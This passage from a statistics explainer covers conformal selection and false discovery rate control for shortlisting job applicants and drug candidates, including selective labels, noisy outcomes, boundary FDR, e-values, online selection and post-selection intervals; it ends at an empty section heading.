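Step 4 ensures that the final list is at least as long as the length used to judge each person on it, so each error makes up no more of the list than the calculation allowed. This version often selects too few candidates, so Jin and Candès also offer versions that multiply each *L*<sub>*j*</sub> by a random number between 0 and 1 before step 4.

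Jin and Candès tested the method on the HIV molecules by making the calibration data favour those with high predicted activity, as a laboratory's own choices might. Over 200 runs, the FDR stayed within targets of 10%, 20% and 50%, apart from random variation. However, they had set each molecule's probability of inclusion, so they knew the exact weights, which real users do not. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) reports a similar experiment on measurements of aerofoil noise, with candidates arriving one at a time. With ordinary p-values, the FDR rose above the 30% target, while two of the weighted procedures kept it within the target throughout.

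Users normally have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second model to distinguish past candidates from new ones. If every estimated weight is within a factor of 1.2 of the true one, Jin and Candès's upper bound on the FDR is about 14% for a 10% target. If the estimates can be off by a factor of 2, the bound is almost 40% in a large pool.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds two conditions that must hold however good the estimates are. The records must include every kind of candidate in the new pool, and the relation between features and outcomes must stay the same. If the new pool includes graduates and an employer's records have none, giving some records more weight can't fill the gap. If the job has changed, the old outcomes may be wrong for the new one whatever weights the employer uses.

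### Outcomes known only for those once chosen

In hiring, the largest gap in the records usually comes from the selective labels problem, since the firm never learns how the people it didn't interview would have done. Weighting can correct for this if the firm chose whom to interview using only information in its records and gave every kind of applicant some chance of an interview.

Li and colleagues relied on this assumption when they estimated how well two screening algorithms would have done at the Fortune 500 firm. They gave more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled people the algorithms would have chosen but recruiters seldom chose. By this estimate, 32% of one algorithm's choices and 27% of the other's would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices.

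The assumption was plausible there because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't, except the name of the university, which the researchers had reduced to broader categories. Li and colleagues could also check the assumption, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters had been good at spotting talent from unrecorded details, the strict ones should have chosen better people, but their choices did no better in interviews than those of more lenient recruiters.

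Many employers can't make the same argument. Suppose 100 applicants had identical records, but recruiters also looked at their portfolios and kept no notes. Half the applicants had strong portfolios, and 80% of them were qualified, compared with 20% of the others. The firm interviewed only the 50 with strong portfolios, so its data show that 80% of applicants with this record are qualified, although the true figure is 50%.

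Reweighting can't correct this, because all 50 interviewed applicants have the same recorded features and so get the same weight, which leaves the qualified share at 80%. The records don't include the portfolios or any unsuccessful interviews with people whose portfolios were weak. Non-targets are therefore too rare in the calibration data, and the clipped p-values of new applicants are too small. Calibrating only on non-targets would help if unqualified people had the same scores whether or not they got an interview, but the firm can't check this from its records.

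The records still limit the true share of qualified applicants to between 40% and 90%, because 40 of the 50 interviewed applicants were qualified and the 50 not interviewed might all be qualified or all unqualified. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the decision-maker saw more than the records contain. A single figure requires assuming that nothing unrecorded affected who was interviewed.

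Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, note that data from past decisions can't test that assumption, so they ask how badly it would have to fail to change a conclusion. The user assumes that hidden information changed anyone's odds of being chosen by at most a factor of Γ, then widens the margin of error to allow for this. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, the evidence of a benefit held at Γ = 2 for 7% of the students. An employer could apply the method by treating an interview as the programme. But the guarantee covers one person at a time and doesn't control the FDR of a shortlist. The employer also still has to guess Γ.

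De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even without hidden information. One reason is that a firm may never have interviewed certain kinds of applicants, which leaves no outcomes to reweight.

Differences between recruiters can fill some of these gaps. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have accepted someone whom another rejected. The method requires candidates to be assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, and it provides no information about people whom everyone would reject.

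A firm can also change whom it interviews. One of the algorithms that Li and colleagues studied favoured applicants whose predictions were uncertain, to gather more data about them. It would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 24.3%, while the other algorithm, which picked the highest predictions, would have reduced it to 4.2%. Interviewing applicants with uncertain predictions improves the model, but they are not a random sample. For calibration, the firm would need to interview some applicants at random, as a laboratory does in a pilot. A hundred random interviews would take as many interview slots as about ten openings at the firm in that study.

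### Outcomes recorded with errors

Even a random sample is misleading if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Assays vary from batch to batch, and some managers give more generous ratings than others. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) studied this in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* by adding errors to the calibration outcomes in one of Jin and Candès's simulated settings.

When the errors raised outcomes on average, the FDR rose well above the target level. Generous ratings turn some past non-targets into apparent targets, which no longer count against new candidates. Errors that lowered outcomes on average lowered the FDR and greatly reduced power.

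Errors that averaged zero left the FDR within its target level but reduced power by more than 20%. Such errors do not cancel out among high scorers, because most high scorers are targets. Suppose that 90 of the 100 past candidates with the highest scores were targets, and that errors reverse the outcomes of 10% of the targets and 10% of the non-targets. Nine targets are then recorded as non-targets and one non-target as a target, so the records show 18 non-targets instead of ten, and p-values that depend on this group almost double. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently strict FDR target, symmetric errors make the method too cautious in large samples. The proof assumes that, among candidates with the same features, true outcomes are spread symmetrically around a single peak.

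Their remedy gives each recorded non-target a weight equal to

P(true non-target | features) ÷ P(recorded non-target | features).

In the example, this is 10 ÷ 18, so the 18 recorded non-targets count as 10. The user needs to know how often each kind of error occurs, or estimate it from a small sample with carefully checked outcomes. The user also needs good estimates of the probabilities, which ordinary conformal selection doesn't require. The guarantee holds only for large samples.

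Errors matter only if they move an outcome across the threshold. An employer who requires a rating above 7 can ignore a 9 recorded as an 8, but not a 7 recorded as an 8. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) proves a similar result for medical problems, where researchers must replace an outcome they can't observe with an estimate. The increase in the FDR depends on how many calibration cases end up on the wrong side of the threshold. For the increase to vanish, the analysis requires far more than *m*² log *m* calibration cases, where *m* is the size of the pool. For a pool of 50, that means far more than about 9,800 cases.

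A more serious problem arises when the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of universities, which may use semester grades to stand for an ability that nobody can measure directly. The student placement data use job offers similarly. Suppose a firm's interviewers never hire anyone over 50. Every older applicant is then recorded as a non-target, and conformal selection would count shortlisting one as an error, even if that person would have been the best at the job. A random pilot wouldn't help, because the same interviewers would decide its outcomes.

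None of the corrections can detect this, because they all treat the recorded outcome as success itself or as a noisy measure of it. The employer needs a separate measure of what it wants. Li and colleagues had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of the people hired, and their algorithms' scores appeared to predict both better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. They call this evidence noisy and suggestive, and it covers only people who had passed the interviews.

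## What the guarantee says about one particular shortlist

The guarantee covers only an average, even when the past records match the new pool and the outcomes are correct. The employer in the worked example, who has a list of ten people chosen at a target FDR of 20%, can't use the FDR to determine how many of those ten are unqualified.

### How far one list can be from the average

An FDR of 10% is compatible with nine rounds of hiring in which everyone on the shortlist is qualified and a tenth round in which nobody is. Something close to this happens when the pools contain no targets, because the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure then returns either an empty list or one made up entirely of non-targets.

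The FDR is an average over all rounds, and empty lists count as having a false share of zero, so it can be too optimistic for an employer whose list has names on it. If half of all lists are empty, an FDR of 10% allows an average false share of 20% among the others. In Srivastava and Kassetty's test on molecules with new scaffolds, 12 of the 18 lists were empty at the 10% target. The average false share was 13.9% over all 18 lists, but about 42% over the six that weren't empty.

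Controlling the FDR limits how often a shortlist can have a high FDP. If the FDP averages at most 10%, it can reach 50% in no more than a fifth of repetitions, since otherwise those lists alone would push the average above 10%. By the same reasoning, a user could keep the FDP below 20% in at least nine-tenths of repetitions by setting the target FDR at 2%. But with 99 past cases and 50 applicants, the shortest non-empty list would then have 25 people.

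The share of unqualified people varies more on short lists than on long ones. If each person on a list independently has a 10% chance of being unqualified, more than a fifth of a ten-person list will be unqualified about 7% of the time. For a list of 100, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

A small calibration set adds a second kind of variation, which a longer list doesn't average out because every new applicant is compared with the same past applicants. With 99 past applicants and a p-value cutoff of 0.03, unqualified people who pass the cutoff should make up 3% of all applicants. The actual figure depends on which 99 people are on record, and its 95% range is 0.6% to 7.1%. In a pool of 50, that is an average of 0.3 to 3.6 unqualified people passing. With 999 past applicants, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%.

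Power varies for the same reason. Hennhöfer and Preisach found in simulations that it could differ by tens of percentage points between calibration sets of the same size. One response is to adjust the p-values upward so that they are valid for most individual calibration sets rather than only on average. In tests on eight datasets, they found that the adjustment left useful power only when the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly.

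### Bounds that hold at every cutoff

A user can instead ask for a limit on the FDP of a particular list that holds with, say, 90% probability. With the clipped score and no ties, this limit can be calculated by picturing a shuffled deck of 99 old cards, one for each past applicant, and 50 new ones. At a cutoff of 0.03, the number of unqualified people selected has the same distribution as the number of new cards dealt before the third old one. That number averages 1.5 and is three or fewer 90% of the time. For the employer's list of ten, the 90% bound on the FDP is therefore three of the ten, or 30%, which is twice the BH estimate of 15%.

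That bound holds only if the employer chose the cutoff of 0.03 beforehand. An employer who compares several cutoffs first needs bounds that are all correct at the same time. A crude solution is to divide the permitted 10% risk of error between the cutoffs, which gives the last column here:

| Cutoff | People selected | BH estimate of the false share | 90% bound, cutoff fixed beforehand | 90% bounds that hold together |
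|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 7 | 14% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 13 | 23% | 46% | 54% |

Song and colleagues developed a less crude method that covers every cutoff between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Simulate the shuffled deck many times. For each simulation, record *F*(*t*), the share of new cases with a p-value of at most *t*, at every cutoff *t*.
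2. *F*(*t*) averages *t*, so find the largest value of (*F*(*t*) − *t*) ÷ √(*t*(1 − *t*)) in each simulation.
3. Choose a number *T* that about 90% of these largest values do not exceed.
4. At every cutoff, use the bound

FDP(*t*) ≤ *m* × (*t* + *T*√(*t*(1 − *t*))) ÷ number of candidates selected at *t*,

where *m* is the size of the pool.

The square root makes the bound tighter at small cutoffs, which most shortlists use. Song and colleagues tighten it further by using the fact that adding three people to a list can add at most three errors.

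Step 2 usually leaves out cutoffs below 0.01 and above 0.99, where chance variation would make *T* too large. For any cutoff below 0.01, the method then allows for as many errors as it does at 0.01. A laboratory looking for rare targets would have to change this setting. In the HIV data, for example, the cutoff for a 10% FDR was about 0.0003, and the bound from 0.01 would allow for more than 80 errors, which is useless for a list of 26 molecules.

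Song and colleagues tested the method on the DAVIS drug-protein data with a 90% confidence level. In 92 of 100 runs, the bound was above the true FDP at every cutoff. Because the bound covers all cutoffs, it can be loose at the cutoff the user picks, including the BH cutoff. The bound also requires exchangeability, so it doesn't help when the new pool differs from the records.

### The last person on the list

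Errors tend to be more common near the cutoff. If the employer had accepted an FDR of 25%, BH would have selected 13 people instead of ten, with an estimated false share of 23%. Moving the cutoff from 0.03 to 0.06 adds three people and raises the expected number of unqualified people on the list from 1.5 to 3, so each of the three has an estimated 50% chance of being unqualified. The full list still meets the 25% limit because the estimated false share among the first ten is lower.

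Statisticians call such candidates *free-riders*. If five more outstanding applicants, each with a p-value of 0.01, joined the original pool, BH at a 20% target would select 18 people. These would include the three with p-values of 0.06 who were not selected before, even though the employer has learned nothing new about them.

Gao, Roquain and Xiang (2026), in *Conformal novelty detection with false discovery rate control at the boundary*, show how large the effect can be in a test on small photographs, with vehicles as targets and animals as non-targets. Half of the 1,000 new images were animals, so BH at a 20% level should give an FDR of at most 10%. In one randomly chosen run, it selected 497 images, and 11 of the 20 closest to the cutoff were animals. Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, report a simulation in which half the null hypotheses were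 true. At a 20% level, the last hypothesis BH rejected was more than 50% likely to be a false discovery.

The *boundary false discovery rate* is the probability that the last candidate selected, the one with the largest p-value, is a non-target. An empty list counts as no error. Mostow, Ignatiadis and Xiang (2026) point out in *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* that the ordinary FDR can similarly be described as the probability that a candidate drawn at random from the list is a non-target.

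Soloff, Xiang and Fithian introduced the *support-line rule* in 2024 to control the boundary rate. BH goes as far down the list as its limits allow. The support-line rule stops at the *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is *furthest below* its limit:

*k* = the value from 0 to *m* that maximises *qk*/*m* − *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub>, with *p*<sub>(0)</sub> = 0.

For the employer's 50 applicants and a *q* of 25%:

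| People selected | Largest p-value among them | Limit | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.065 | 0.005 |

BH selects 13 people and the support-line rule selects 10. Going from 10 to 13 raises BH's limit by 0.015, but it raises the largest p-value on the shortlist by 0.03. The three extra people therefore qualify under BH only because the tenth person's p-value was far enough below the limit.

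The rule can also drop a candidate because a rival's evidence gets stronger. With two candidates and a *q* of 20%, it selects both if their p-values are 0.10 and 0.15. If the first p-value falls to 0.025, it selects only the first candidate, although the second p-value hasn't changed. Mostow and colleagues argue that this is natural when the aim is to control the error rate of the last selection, but a rejected applicant might find it hard to accept.

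If the p-values are independent, and uniform for non-targets, the boundary rate equals *q* times the share of non-targets. Conformal p-values aren't independent, and they move in steps. Gao and colleagues studied the version that calibrates on non-targets only. They proved that with *n* past non-targets and *m*<sub>0</sub> non-targets in the pool,

boundary FDR ≤ *q* × *m*<sub>0</sub>/*m* + *m*<sub>0</sub>/(*n* + 1).

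The second term can matter even with a perfect model. Suppose a pool has ten qualified and 40 unqualified applicants, and the model scores every qualified person above every unqualified one. The employer has 79 unqualified people on record. The best unqualified applicant outscores all 79 with a probability of 40 ÷ 119, or 34%. That applicant then has the same p-value as the ten qualified ones, and at a *q* of 20% the support-line rule selects all 11. The last person selected is therefore unqualified at least 34% of the time.

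To restore the guarantee, Gao and colleagues subtract *m*/(*n* + 1) from *q* before applying the rule, and select nobody if the result is zero or less. With the employer's 79 past non-targets and a pool of 50, the correction is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percentage points, which is more than the 20% target. The employer would need at least 250 past non-targets before the corrected rule could select anyone from a pool of that size. With 999, the correction would be five points, leaving 15%.

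The image test had the same problem, since 1,000 new images and 2,000 past animals also give a correction of about 50 points. Gao and colleagues avoid it by applying the rule to a random subsample of the pool and using the resulting score cutoff for the whole pool. A subsample of 100 images reduces the correction to five points. The images that BH selected but this version left out had a much higher share of false selections than the full BH list.

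The subsampled result depends on a random draw. Taking the median list length over many draws makes it more stable but doubles the proven limit on the boundary rate. Mostow and Xiang show that raising *q* with corrections like Storey's can also increase power. In their simulations, some of these corrections failed to control the boundary rate when the test results were strongly correlated.

A limit on the boundary rate protects the whole list only if higher scores go with better candidates, so that the last candidate on the list is the riskiest choice. This assumption fails for docking scores, where artifacts collect at the very top of the ranking.

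### Places, levels and models chosen after looking

Many employers have a fixed number of interview places, but BH determines how many people are selected. No method can guarantee both a list of ten and an FDR of 20% for every pool, because if a pool has no qualified applicants, every selection is wrong. If BH selects only six people for ten places, the employer has to leave four places empty or give up the guarantee.

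An employer with five places and a BH list of ten can draw five names at random and keep the FDR limit, because a random draw has, on average, the same share of false positives as the full list. Taking the five highest scorers will usually work better, but the BH theorem doesn't cover that choice, and with docking scores it could work worse.

Raising *q* until the list is long enough can also make the final *q* understate the true FDP. Suppose an employer starts at 5% and goes up in steps of five points until BH selects somebody. If no applicant is qualified and the p-values are independent, BH selects somebody at level *q* with probability *q*, so the search is equally likely to stop at any level from 5% to 100%. The final *q* averages 52.5%, although everyone selected is unqualified, and the ratio of the true FDP to the final *q* averages 3.6. Song and colleagues imitated such a search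 on the DAVIS data, raising *q* until the list included at least 5% of the pool, and found that the final *q* understated the true FDP.

Trying several models has a similar effect. With the false discovery rate controlled at 10% and no targets in the pool, one model produces a list at most 10% of the time. If a laboratory tries 20 models whose results are independent and keeps any list it gets, it can end up with one 88% of the time. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this increase but doesn't remove it.

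*E-values*, the measure of evidence that Nair and colleagues used to build diverse shortlists, allow the level to be chosen later. An e-value is like the payout of a one-dollar bet that a candidate is a target. If payouts on real targets count as zero, the bet pays no more than a dollar on average, so a payout of $25 is strong evidence that the candidate is a target.

*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* gives each candidate and each past case a positive evidence score *S*, using a value close to zero for past targets. With *n* past cases, the e-value of a new candidate *j* is

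*E*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*n* + 1) × *S*<sub>*j*</sub> ÷ (*S*<sub>1</sub> + … + *S*<sub>*n*</sub> + *S*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The e-value is the candidate's score divided by the average score of the candidate and the past cases together. If the candidate is exchangeable with the past cases, each has the same expected share of the total score, so the e-value averages 1. As with conformal p-values, using the required threshold in place of the unknown outcome can't exaggerate the evidence when the candidate is a non-target.

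The formula doesn't involve *q*, which is why the user can choose the level later. The *post-hoc conformal selection* method ranks the candidates by e-value and calculates an error level for every possible list length *k*:

declared level = *m* ÷ (*k* × *k*-th largest e-value), or 100% if that is smaller.

If the 15th-largest e-value among the 50 applicants is 8, a list of 15 has a declared level of 50 ÷ 120, or 42%. An employer with a fixed number of places can fill them all and report the level for that length, but this error level varies from pool to pool.

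Having few past cases is still a problem, because no e-value can exceed *n* + 1. With 99 past applicants, a list with one name can't have a declared level below 50%. For a level of 20%, the list must have at least three people, the same minimum as with p-values.

The FDP divided by the declared level is guaranteed to average at most 1, however the user later chooses among the lists, because the proof covers all the lists at once. The proof is the same as the one for diverse shortlists, with the declared level in place of *q*.

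The declared levels can still be too low on average. Suppose that in half of all rounds an employer declares 10% and makes no errors, and in the other half declares 50% and selects only unqualified people. The ratio averages (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1, so the guarantee holds. But the FDR is 50%, while the declared level averages 30%. The FDR and the average declared level are closer when the declared level varies little between rounds.

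*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* compares the e-value method with three alternatives on the 215 student records and on the Shuttle set of 58,000 sensor readings. The first alternative chose a BH level after looking, and its errors exceeded the declared level on average. The second chose the level on half of the calibration data and applied it with the other half. The third used a simultaneous bound like that of Song and colleagues. The second and third were valid but too cautious. The e-value method had an average ratio closest to 1. On the Shuttle data, where each list had to include at least 10% of the pool, it met that requirement in every run, while the data-splitting method often did not.

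On a third dataset, of musk and non-musk molecules, ordinary conformal selection often returned lists shorter than the required size. The e-value method always reached that size, but with a higher FDP.

The results also depend on how the user turns model predictions into evidence scores. On the real data, the researchers raised the predicted odds of being a target to the power of 50, so 5% higher odds raised the evidence score about 11-fold. At that power, a few overrated past non-targets can dominate the total and make nearly everyone else's e-value small. The user has to fix the power before seeing the results, like any other part of the model.

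The simplest valid way to choose between models is still to use a third group of past cases, though Bai and Jin's OptCS avoids the need for one. Another option is to average each candidate's e-values from several models instead of picking the best model. If each model's e-value averages at most 1 for non-targets, so does the combined e-value. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe this kind of averaging for repeated splits of the data, where it makes the shortlist depend less on any one random split.

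### Candidates who arrive one at a time

Employers often invite people to interview before all the applications are in. Running BH again after each arrival can remove someone it previously selected. Liu and colleagues give an example with a 10% target. The first applicant has a p-value of 0.1 and is alone in the pool, so BH selects that person. The second has a p-value of 0.2. With two candidates, the limits are 0.05 and 0.1, so BH now selects nobody, and the employer would have to withdraw the first invitation.

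Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving each arrival a fixed share of the error budget. The *t*-th applicant gets a share *γ*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the shares add up to at most 1. After each arrival, the method finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of the applicants so far have

*p*<sub>*j*</sub> ≤ *k* × *q* × *γ*<sub>*j*</sub>,

and selects everyone who meets this condition. New arrivals can increase *k* but never reduce it, so nobody loses a place. Someone the method passed over can still get in later if *k* grows.

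An employer who knows that 50 people will apply can give each a share of 1/50. The final list is then exactly the BH list, although some people may have to wait for their invitations. If the number of applicants is unknown, the shares have to shrink over time. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues made each share 1% smaller than the one before. In hiring, this would penalise people for applying late, because for the same *k* the 200th applicant would need a p-value about seven times smaller than the first, and the 400th would need one about 55 times smaller.

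The FDR stays within the target at any moment fixed in advance, provided that past and new applicants are exchangeable. The theorem doesn't cover an employer who stops as soon as the places are full, because the stopping time then depends on the results. Besides the recruitment records, Liu and colleagues tested the method on a stream of answers from a language model, where the aim was to select good answers. With 400 calibration cases and 200 new answers, the average FDP stayed below every target FDR they tried.

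Their method gets no feedback on whether its selections were right. The 2025 paper *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing* covers the case where true outcomes arrive after each decision, immediately or with a delay, and uses them to adjust later cutoffs. This can raise power, because a candidate who turns out to be a target can't be a false selection, so the error budget set aside for that candidate becomes available again. A laboratory that eventually tests every compound could provide such feedback. An employer usually learns only how the people it interviewed turned out, so adding their outcomes to the calibration data would bring back the selective labels problem.

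## Estimating how good the chosen candidates are

FDR control limits the share of a shortlist that misses the requirement. It doesn't correct the inflated scores of the people on the list or show how far above or below the requirement they are. Suppose an employer wants performance ratings above 7 and shortlists ten people, each with a predicted rating of 9. If nine of them turn out to rate 7.1 and one rates 6.9, the false discovery proportion is 10%. It is also 10% if nine rate 9 and one rates 2. The first group averages 7.1 and the second 8.3, both below the predicted 9.

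### Shrinking scores towards the average

*Shrinkage* moves each score towards the pool's average to allow for the error in it. If true quality and errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors average zero, the best estimate is

estimated quality = average + reliability × (score − average),

where reliability is again the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. In the earlier model with equal variances, the formula halves each score's distance from the average.

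Some algebra shows why this removes the average inflation. Let *Q* be a candidate's quality and *E* the error, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the score is *Q* + *E*. After halving, the remaining error is

*Q* − (*Q* + *E*)/2 = (*Q* − *E*)/2.

*Q* and *E* have the same variance, so *Q* − *E* is uncorrelated with *Q* + *E*. Because the variables are normal, *Q* − *E* and *Q* + *E* are also independent. The remaining error therefore averages zero at every score, including the highest.

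The error in each candidate's estimated quality has a standard deviation of 0.71. A candidate who scores 3.77, for example, has an estimated quality of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.27. The average quality of 100 shortlisted candidates is much more certain, within about 0.14 of the estimate, because individual errors largely cancel out.

All this depends on knowing the reliability, and the scores alone don't reveal it. In each row below, the scores have a variance of 2, so they look exactly the same to the user:

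| True reliability | Top 1%: average score | After halving | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 75% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.83 |

A user can estimate the reliability from past candidates with known outcomes, or from repeated scores if their errors are independent.

Shrinkage can also fail when the variances are right but the distribution has a different shape. Suppose that 99% of compounds have a true effect of 0 and 1% have an effect of 10, and the measurement errors still have a standard deviation of 1. The effects have a variance of about 1, so the formula again halves the scores. But the top 1% of scores average about 10 and almost all belong to compounds with a true effect of 10, so halving them makes the estimates about half the true effect. Docking artifacts cause the opposite problem, because a very high score may be almost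 entirely error, and halving it still leaves the estimate far too high.

### Checking a random sample

Testing a random sample of the shortlist requires fewer assumptions. Suppose a laboratory tests 30 compounds chosen at random from a shortlist of several thousand, and 24 work. The estimated hit rate for the whole shortlist is then 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. If the true hit rate were 61%, 24 or more of the 30 would work only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 92%, 24 or fewer would work about as rarely.

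The winner's curse doesn't affect this estimate because the new tests played no part in choosing the compounds. The estimate is valid even if the model is poor and the past records are unrepresentative, as long as the laboratory draws the sample at random and measures the outcomes correctly. Testing the 30 highest scorers instead would give the hit rate for those 30, which could differ from the rate further down the list.

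The average measured strength of the sampled compounds also estimates the average for the whole list. But precision improves slowly as the sample grows. If 96 of 120 compounds worked, the interval for the success rate would still run from about 72% to 87%.

If the laboratory had chosen the list at a target FDR of 10%, six failures in 30 would be only weak evidence that the true failure rate was higher, because a list with a true rate of 10% would produce six or more about 7% of the time. The laboratory could test more compounds before deciding whether to pay for the rest. If it samples several shortlists and keeps the one with the best result, that result will again overstate how good the list is.

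### Intervals for the winner

A laboratory that has measured every candidate may want to know how good the one with the highest measurement really is. Suppose it measures 100 compounds with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for each compound is its measurement plus or minus 1.96. If all the compounds are equally good, the interval for the compound with the highest measurement misses its true value 92% of the time, because it misses whenever the largest of the 100 errors exceeds 1.96.

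One solution is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all 100 true values at once with 95% probability, so that the winner's interval is reliable whichever compound wins. Bonferroni's correction does this by widening the margin to 3.48, which is wider than necessary if most of the compounds had no chance of winning.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce this waste with the *zoom correction*. They consider every possible set of true values for the candidates and reject the sets that fit the measurements badly. The test allows smaller discrepancies for candidates near the top than for those far below, which could hardly have won. The winner's interval consists of the values that the winner takes in the remaining sets.

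Suppose ten of the 100 compounds, including the winner, measure within a point of each other, and the other 90 are at least 20 points lower. The zoom correction then allows for only ten candidates, and the margin falls to about 2.81. If no other compound were close to the winner, the margin would be close to the usual 1.96. The method can also cover the top *k* candidates together. It works for any dependence between the errors, provided the user knows how likely large errors are.

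The zoom correction may offer little improvement for a typical pool. In its Bonferroni-based version, the lower end of the interval improves only if the weakest candidate scores more than four Bonferroni margins below the winner. For 100 candidates, that gap is about 14 standard errors. In the normal model with equal signal and noise, the scores of even 1,000 candidates span only about nine standard errors.

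*Conditional* intervals account for this particular candidate having won. If the winner measures 3.0 and the runner-up 2.9, the laboratory is interested in the winner only because it measured above 2.9. The interval includes every true value for which 3.0 would be an unsurprising result among measurements above 2.9. A very poor compound that got past 2.9 would usually do so by a tiny amount, so a narrow win can't rule out very low true values. The 95% interval runs from about −34 to 4. With the runner-up at 0, it would run from about 0.96 to 4.96, almost the same as the usual interval. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives an approximation in which the lower end falls in inverse proportion to the winner's lead, which is why near-ties make the interval so wide.

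Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed *hybrid* intervals to avoid such extreme lengths. The user first uses a small part of the permitted error, say 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to compute intervals that cover all the candidates at once. The user then computes a conditional interval for the winner, assuming that its true value lies within its first interval. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains that this keeps the interval from becoming extremely long, because the first step has already ruled out true values far from the measurements. With two compounds that measure 3.0 and 2.9, the hybrid interval can't extend below about zero. Conditional and hybrid intervals usually require normal errors with known variances and correlations.

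The hybrid method gives up part of the conditional guarantee, because its intervals are reliable only on average over whichever candidate wins (*Infer-and-widen, or not?*, 2024). *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to know how well drug A works after it has won a trial. That person needs a guarantee that holds when drug A wins. An average guarantee may be enough to find out whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment that is.

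No correction was best in every setting that Berman and colleagues simulated. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly. When they were similar, choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another worked better. Hybrid intervals were wider than necessary.

These methods assume that each estimate is right on average before anyone picks the winner. That assumption is reasonable for repeated laboratory measurements, or for the hit rates of several models on the same test cases, but much less so for a model's predictions about individual applicants, which may be systematically too high for some kinds of people. Bastani and colleagues warn that corrections designed for a fixed set of options don't carry over to decisions tailored to individuals.

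### Prediction intervals for selected candidates

Conformal prediction can provide a range for each candidate's outcome without assuming that the model is right on average. An ordinary 90% conformal interval contains the outcome of a randomly drawn new candidate at least 90% of the time, but it can miss the outcome much more often for new candidates whom the user picked for their high scores.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed intervals with *selection-conditional coverage*:

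P(outcome lies in the interval | the candidate is selected) ≥ 90%.

JOMI compares a selected newcomer only with past candidates who would have been selected in the newcomer's place. To find them, the user swaps the newcomer with each past candidate in turn and reruns the selection. If the employer takes the ten highest-scoring newcomers, the comparison group is the past candidates who outscored every newcomer left out.

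Suppose there are 39 such applicants. If the newcomer's prediction error (actual rating minus predicted rating) is ranked with theirs, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places. In 36 of them, or 90%, it lies between the second-lowest and second-highest of their errors. If those two errors are −2.5 and +0.5, a newcomer with a predicted rating of 8.5 gets an interval from 6 to 9. If the corresponding errors for all past applicants are −1.5 and +1.5, the ordinary interval runs from 7 to 10, because it does not account for the inflation among high scorers.

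The guarantee requires exchangeability and a selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the past cases. It also covers candidates chosen by conformal selection, so an employer can control the FDR and then report an interval for each person on the list. But the comparison group can be too small. A two-sided 90% interval needs at least 19 past cases in that group, and a laboratory that selects the top 0.1% with 999 calibration compounds can expect only about one.

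The *false coverage rate* (FCR) is the average share of selected candidates whose outcomes fall outside their intervals, counted as zero if nobody is selected. Jin and Ren show that it can be weak protection when there are few candidates. Suppose the employer selects the only newcomer in 10% of repetitions, and the interval is wrong each time. The FCR is only 10%, because the repetitions with no selection count as zero. Selection-conditional coverage rules this out by limiting the error rate among the repetitions in which the newcomer is selected.

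FCR control is more useful for long lists, especially if the user wants to report only informative intervals. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of reporting only informative sets, using 30 images that each show a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. Ordinary 90% prediction sets missed the right answer for three images. Nine sets contained all three possible answers, so they could not be wrong but were uninformative. Dropping them left three errors among 21 sets, which raised the error rate from 10% to 14%. JOMI reduced the errors to two, but enlarged some sets and made five of them uninformative.

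Their own method, SCIP, starts from the statements the user would find informative, such as that a rating lies within a range no wider than two points. It proposes one such statement for each newcomer, scores how trustworthy the statement is, and converts that score into a conformal p-value. It then uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select which statements to report. In the image example, SCIP reported 21 informative statements, of which two were wrong, just under 10%. If the only statement allowed is "above 7", the FCR equals the FDR. Like conformal selection, SCIP needs exchangeable past cases.

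### How much of the promised gain survived in refugee matching

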